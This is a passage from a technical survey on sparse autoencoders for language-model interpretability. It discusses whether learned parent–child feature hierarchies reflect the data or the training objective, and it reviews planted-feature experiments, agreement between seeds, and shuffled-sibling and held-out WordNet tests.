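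Inputs with a single active feature are a more promising substitute for anchor words. Once the fixed offset is subtracted, such an input is a multiple of the feature's atom. If other inputs vary freely, several inputs on exactly the same line through the origin would reveal the atom. This method works even when there are more atoms than dimensions, whereas a search for corners can fail. For example, three atoms in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart, can produce every vector in the plane, so the data have no corners.

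This substitute is unrealistic for language models if their activations really contain tens of features per input, as SAEs typically use. Under a strict hierarchy, it cannot hold for any child feature. "Comma" never occurs without "punctuation", so the simplest comma input is z_p p + z_c c, where p and c are the punctuation and comma directions. If the strengths z_p and z_c are always 1, all such inputs lie on the same line, and the method would return the merged direction p + c.

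If the strengths vary, some commas may be nearly pure. For example, if the two strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the smallest ratio of parent to child strength among 1,000 commas is about 0.002 on average. But to use that input, we would have to recognise it as nearly pure, and noise and other features would have to be even weaker in it than the parent.

Single-feature inputs can therefore identify only the roots of a strict hierarchy. For a lower feature, the closest equivalent is a set of inputs on which only that feature and its ancestors are active, and these inputs again determine only the path subspace.

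## Testing whether a learned hierarchy comes from the data or from the prior

No theorem covers strict hierarchies in real activations, so the alternative is to test the training method. One can run it on data with a known hierarchy, then change things that should not affect the result. If part of the learned tree changes when only the training rule changes, that part came from the rule.

| Test | Part of the dictionary it tests | Pass | Failure |
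|---|---|---|---|
| Planted features with a known tree | Firing sets, path subspaces and links | All match the planted ones | Missing parents or wrong links |
| Planted features with no tree | Links | Almost no links, or links that don't improve the fit | A tree as convincing as on hierarchical data |
| Repeated seeds | Any part, but only whether it is reproducible | Same planes and links in every run | Planes or links differ between runs |
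| Changed prefix sizes, weights and child frequencies | Atom directions and links | Both stay put | Parents rotate or lose their children |
| Shuffled siblings | Links | Real families score higher than random ones | Random families score as high |
| Held-out families | Links outside the examples used to design the test | Similar effect on new families | The effect disappears |

### Planted features

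The first test is to train on artificial activations generated from a chosen tree, directions and strengths. In a strict hierarchy, one should compare the learned path subspaces with the planted ones and score each child's own direction separately.

Firing sets should also be scored separately. In the comma example, full absorption leaves the punctuation atom pointing exactly along p, but the atom fails to fire on 60 of its 100 inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) criticises the usual evaluations for measuring how well atoms align with true directions and treating this as evidence of when the atoms fire.

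Planting the same tree in two datasets, with a different angle between parent and child in each, can show whether the learned child direction comes from the data or the prior. For example, the child's direction could have a cosine of 0 with its parent's in the first dataset and 0.5 in the second. Nested training favours perpendicular atoms, so it would tend to learn a child atom perpendicular to the parent's in both. The first result would look like perfect recovery, but in the second the learned atom would have a cosine of only 0.87 with the planted direction. Success at a single angle, such as the Matryoshka SAE's on its toy tree, is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform at another.

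The control data has no tree because all features fire independently, though their directions and firing rates are the same as in the hierarchical data. A method that infers links between features passes if it finds almost none in the control. A method with built-in links always returns a tree, so it passes if the tree improves the reconstruction of new inputs on the hierarchical data but not on the control.

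### An experiment with 256 planted features

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, poses the theoretical version of the first test as an open problem, asking when every optimal L1-penalised dictionary recovers the true directions of features that tend to occur together, and when it merges the features instead. The research agenda that accompanies this survey shows that for two features, one nested in the other, the optimal dictionary merges them, with one atom along the parent and one along the normalised sum of parent and child.

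The same agenda specifies an experiment, MAIS-O43, to find where trained SAEs switch from recovering features to merging them. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports the first results. The data contain 256 features, each a random direction in 64 dimensions. The features are arranged in 128 pairs, and an adjustable share of the pairs is nested. A nested child is active on one input in 1,024, and every other feature on one in 32. Feature strengths vary between 1 and 2.

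The full grid has 165 combinations of nesting, penalty strength and dictionary size, with 20 random seeds for each. Plascencia followed the full protocol for ten combinations, training 200 ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. A run counts as a recovery if each of the 256 features has its own atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. An atom counts as merged if it lies within 0.05 of a positive combination of two features and its cosine similarity with each feature is at most 0.9.

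None of the 200 runs recovered the dictionary, and none contained a merged atom. Five of the ten combinations show the pattern:

| Nested pairs | Penalty | Atoms | Median best cosine | Active atoms per input | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 123 | 8 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 78 | 6 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 115 | 6 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 115 | 4 |
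| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 120 | 6 |

For comparison, 256 random atoms would have a median best cosine of about 0.34. Across all ten combinations, the share of atoms active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share, although this counts any atom with a coefficient above 10⁻⁸ as active. The reconstruction error was roughly 0.1% or less of the activations' average squared length. Such a low error is unsurprising with so many active atoms, because any 64 linearly independent atoms can reproduce every vector in 64 dimensions if the coefficients may have either sign. Codes this dense therefore hardly constrain the dictionary.

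Training twice as long at the best-aligned 256-atom setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also ran the whole grid with ordinary minibatch training, which is much faster, and found no recovery and no merged atoms in 3,300 runs.

The first row of the table is the most informative because its data contain no hierarchy. The features are independent, and random directions in 64 dimensions satisfy the spark condition for up to 32 active atoms. The failure therefore cannot be explained by the kind of non-uniqueness that the parent–child exchange causes.

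A weak encoder might be the cause. If the encoder used the true atoms as its weights and eight features were active, overlaps between directions would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.54 to each atom's response. About eight inactive atoms would then respond more strongly than 1, the lowest true strength, so a single threshold could not separate them from the active ones. Plascencia lists the encoder, the large number of features, the finite sample and the path of training as possible causes, without choosing among them.

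Most atoms are far from any feature or pair of features, so the absence of merged atoms is not evidence that these SAEs preserve parents. The definitions also leave some atoms unclassified. For perpendicular directions, a child atom along c + δp counts as recovered up to δ = 0.33 and as merged only from δ = 0.48, so an atom between those values counts as neither. Increasing the nesting also makes children 32 times rarer, so its effect on alignment mixes the effects of dependence and rarity. A control with equally rare but independent features would separate the two.

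The result may not extend to other designs. Tang and colleagues built an easier benchmark with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. TopK and Matryoshka SAEs with 16,000 latents recovered about 84% of these features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. Recovery was judged by the same cosine threshold, applied to encoder directions.

### Failed training or several right answers

When a trained dictionary differs from the planted one, the loss can help to explain why. One can fix the decoder at the planted atoms, train only the encoder, and compare the total loss with that of an ordinary run:

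| Loss with planted atoms | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower | Training failed to find a better dictionary |
| Equal | The data and the training rule both leave the choice open |
| Higher | The training rule prefers another dictionary |

The comma example with an L1 penalty belongs in the last row because the planted dictionary has a higher penalty than the other (160 compared with 125), although both reconstruct everything.

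Tang and colleagues give a small example of the first row. Two perpendicular features never occur together, and an SAE has two atoms but may use only one per input. The SAE can reach a solution where one atom fires for both features and points halfway between them, while the other is dead. The error is ½ on each input. This is a partial minimum because the error falls only if the encoder and decoder change together so that the dead atom takes over one feature.

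They prove that partial minima are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the atoms so that some atom responds to several features, there is a partial minimum with that pattern and a positive loss. A hierarchy allows many such divisions, including one in which an atom for dogs responds to every breed except border collies.

The proof uses an approximate loss that includes only inputs with a single active feature. A "parent" here is a set of subconcepts with no direction of its own, so the theorem explains how training can get stuck with an incomplete group but does not cover the comma example.

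One way to check whether training got stuck is resampling, which restarts dead atoms in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower than without resampling, so the original run had not reached the best available solution.

Another check is to use a stronger encoder. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* generated data from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs that allow negative coefficients. With the usual near-linear encoder, matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine of 0.933, but the supports of the two runs' codes overlapped by only 0.487 (shared atoms divided by all atoms used by either code). An encoder that refines its code over several steps raised these figures to 0.999 and 0.997, so the data did determine the dictionary and codes.

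Even without planted features, one can check whether a dictionary is close to an optimum of its objective. Dorrell derives a condition that links the angles between atoms to how they fire. For example, two atoms that point in similar directions are unstable if at least one of them is always active. Real SAEs satisfy the condition on their training data but increasingly violate it on more distant data. This suggests that these SAEs were trained reasonably well, but that their atoms are adapted to a particular collection of inputs. A merged dictionary can also satisfy the condition, because it may be the optimum.

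### What agreement between seeds is worth

Song and colleagues compare two runs by matching the runs' atoms one to one to maximize the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. This average was about 0.80 for language-model activations. Earlier work had found that standard SAEs sometimes share as little as 30% of their features. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between runs rose and fell with agreement with the true atoms, and they propose using agreement between runs as a substitute when the true atoms are unknown.

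Similar atoms do not guarantee similar codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* constructs a dictionary for which different encoders reconstruct the data equally well with different supports. It also measured both kinds of agreement on real activations, using 4,096 atoms with 40 active per input:

| Network and SAE | Average cosine of matched atoms | Overlap of supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.813 | 0.398 |
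| Pythia-160M, negative coefficients allowed | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| DINOv2, TopK | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2, negative coefficients allowed | 0.862 | 0.524 |

An overlap of 0.398 means two runs share about 23 of the 40 atoms they use on an input. A hierarchy inferred from co-activation depends on which atoms each input uses, so its links could easily differ between runs whose atoms look alike.

In hierarchical data, high agreement between seeds can come from the prior alone. Suppose 20 seeds all reach the L1 optimum in the comma example. Every run returns the same atom along p + c, so the agreement between runs is 1, but its cosine with the true comma direction is 0.71. With the L2 tree norm, every run would return the same partly absorbed atom. The seed changes only the starting point, so repeated runs cannot reveal a preference built into the objective.

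Song and colleagues' artificial data could not show this problem because the features fired in random combinations. The theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* excludes it by assuming that, for every atom, two inputs can share that atom and no other. A strict hierarchy violates this assumption because any two inputs that share the "comma" atom also share the "punctuation mark" atom.

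Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries shows that, with enough atoms, the L1 problem becomes convex when written in terms of the similarities between codes, so every local minimum is global. Well-trained runs would all reach the same loss, but the optimal dictionary would give every direction that occurs in the data its own atom.

Disagreement between seeds is easier to interpret if one measures the plane spanned by each parent and child separately from the child's direction within it. If only the direction changes, the likely cause is the parent–child exchange. If the plane changes, training has probably failed or the pair is not a real family. An average over the whole dictionary can hide either problem. For example, if a tenth of the atoms have a cosine of 0.89 between runs and the rest match perfectly, the average is still about 0.99.

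### Changing the training rule and the data

New seeds leave the objective unchanged, so the next test is to vary it. For a nested SAE, one can move the boundaries between levels or change how much each level counts in the loss, while keeping the parent in an earlier level than its children. If the parent's direction or its set of children changes between these settings, the data alone did not determine it. Removing all protection against absorption would prove little, because even a real parent can then be absorbed.

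One can also change how often the children occur without changing the network, for instance by reducing commas from 60% to 20% of the punctuation marks in the SAE's training text. The network's directions stay fixed, so if the punctuation atom rotates, the cause must be the SAE's training. Both versions of the text should include punctuation marks that have no known child feature, because removing them would remove real information about the parent's direction.

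Changing the dictionary's width can expose hedging in narrow SAEs and absorption in wide ones. In the toy example of Chanin and colleagues, hedging mixes the child's direction into both the encoder and the decoder of the parent's atom, while absorption distorts only the encoder. A mismatch between the two is therefore a sign of absorption. Because hedging would leave them aligned, the close match in *HiPACE* (a median cosine of 0.94) is not evidence against hedging, although the paper treats it as such.

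*HiPACE* also calculates how the penalty's strength can determine whether a parent appears. It assumes K child atoms of the form v + αrᵢ, where v is the family's shared direction and the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other. Each child is active independently of the others, and an input with k active children is the sum of their atoms.

The analysis compares two pure strategies under a penalty of λ per coefficient. Child coding uses an atom for each active child, with no error and a cost of λk. Parent absorption, in the paper's reversed sense of the word, uses only v. It leaves the error α²k and pays for one coefficient, so its cost is α²k + λ. The parent alone is cheaper when

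λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For α² = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With one active child, using the parent alone never gives a lower loss. Using the parent together with some of the r's never gives a lower loss than both pure strategies.

These data contain no separate parent feature. A flat dictionary of K child atoms reproduces every input exactly, and adding a parent is worthwhile only when the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the resulting error. If a parent appears only under strong penalties, and its children's details disappear at the same time, it may be a summary that results from the penalty.

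The paper checked the threshold in each of 30 artificial settings by comparing the two costs on 20,000 samples. The observed transition was always within 5.3% of the prediction. This confirms that the formula can use a typical number of active children, but the check involved no training. Trained TopK SAEs changed strategy within one step of the predicted number of active atoms in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had families of 16, the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the children's differences.

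### Shuffled siblings and held-out families

*HiPACE* then looked for evidence of this threshold in flat TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. It took families of nouns from WordNet and estimated parent and child directions from the model's activations. For each family, it calculated how well the SAE's atoms matched the parent direction minus how well they matched the child directions on average. This gap should be smaller for families whose members differ more, because their threshold is higher.

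The first attempt failed. The researchers had preregistered a different measure, based on how often one atom was the strongest for a whole family, and predicted that its correlation with the threshold would be −0.6 or lower, but it was +0.41. Much of this came from family size, because agreement on one atom is more likely by chance in a small family. After controlling for size, the correlation was +0.14.

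They developed the gap measure afterwards on the same 50 families, which is why the held-out test matters. Before looking at new families, they fixed the measure, the filters and the analysis:

| Layer | Correlation, original families | Correlation, held-out families | Held-out families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

All these correlations control for family size. The results were similar on new families, so the researchers probably did not choose a measure that happened to suit only the first 50.

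The shuffled-sibling test replaced each family's children with nouns from other families, keeping the family's size where possible. In 500 random draws, no shuffled set produced a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer (p = 0.002, the lowest possible value with that many draws). A different measure failed the test at layer 11 (p = 0.108), so the test can reject a score.

This is good evidence that the SAEs' atoms reflect something about real noun families, but weaker evidence for the threshold itself. The formula depends on the number of children active on an input, but the WordNet test uses the size of the whole family. The threshold and the gap also both depend on directions estimated from activations, so the geometry of the families could produce some of the correlation. The nouns within each shuffled family are probably loosely related, to a similar degree in every family,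 which would weaken the correlations for shuffled families even if the threshold played no role. The shuffling also did not match the replacement nouns for frequency or spelling similarity.

The same two tests apply to the links learned by an SAE with built-in links. To measure how much the particular links contribute to reconstruction, one would shuffle the children among parents with similar firing rates, then retrain only the atoms' coefficients. If the shuffled tree reconstructs new inputs as well as the learned tree does, the learned links carry no information about the data.

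Held-out families are also limited because people chose the categories. Bolik and colleagues found that the sets of atoms active on words in a small Gemma 3 model recovered human categories no better than the model's ordinary activations did. The sets also had almost no correlation with human judgements of which members are typical, such as robins among birds. An SAE whose hierarchy correctly describes the activations can therefore still fail a test based on WordNet, because the network may group concepts differently than people do.
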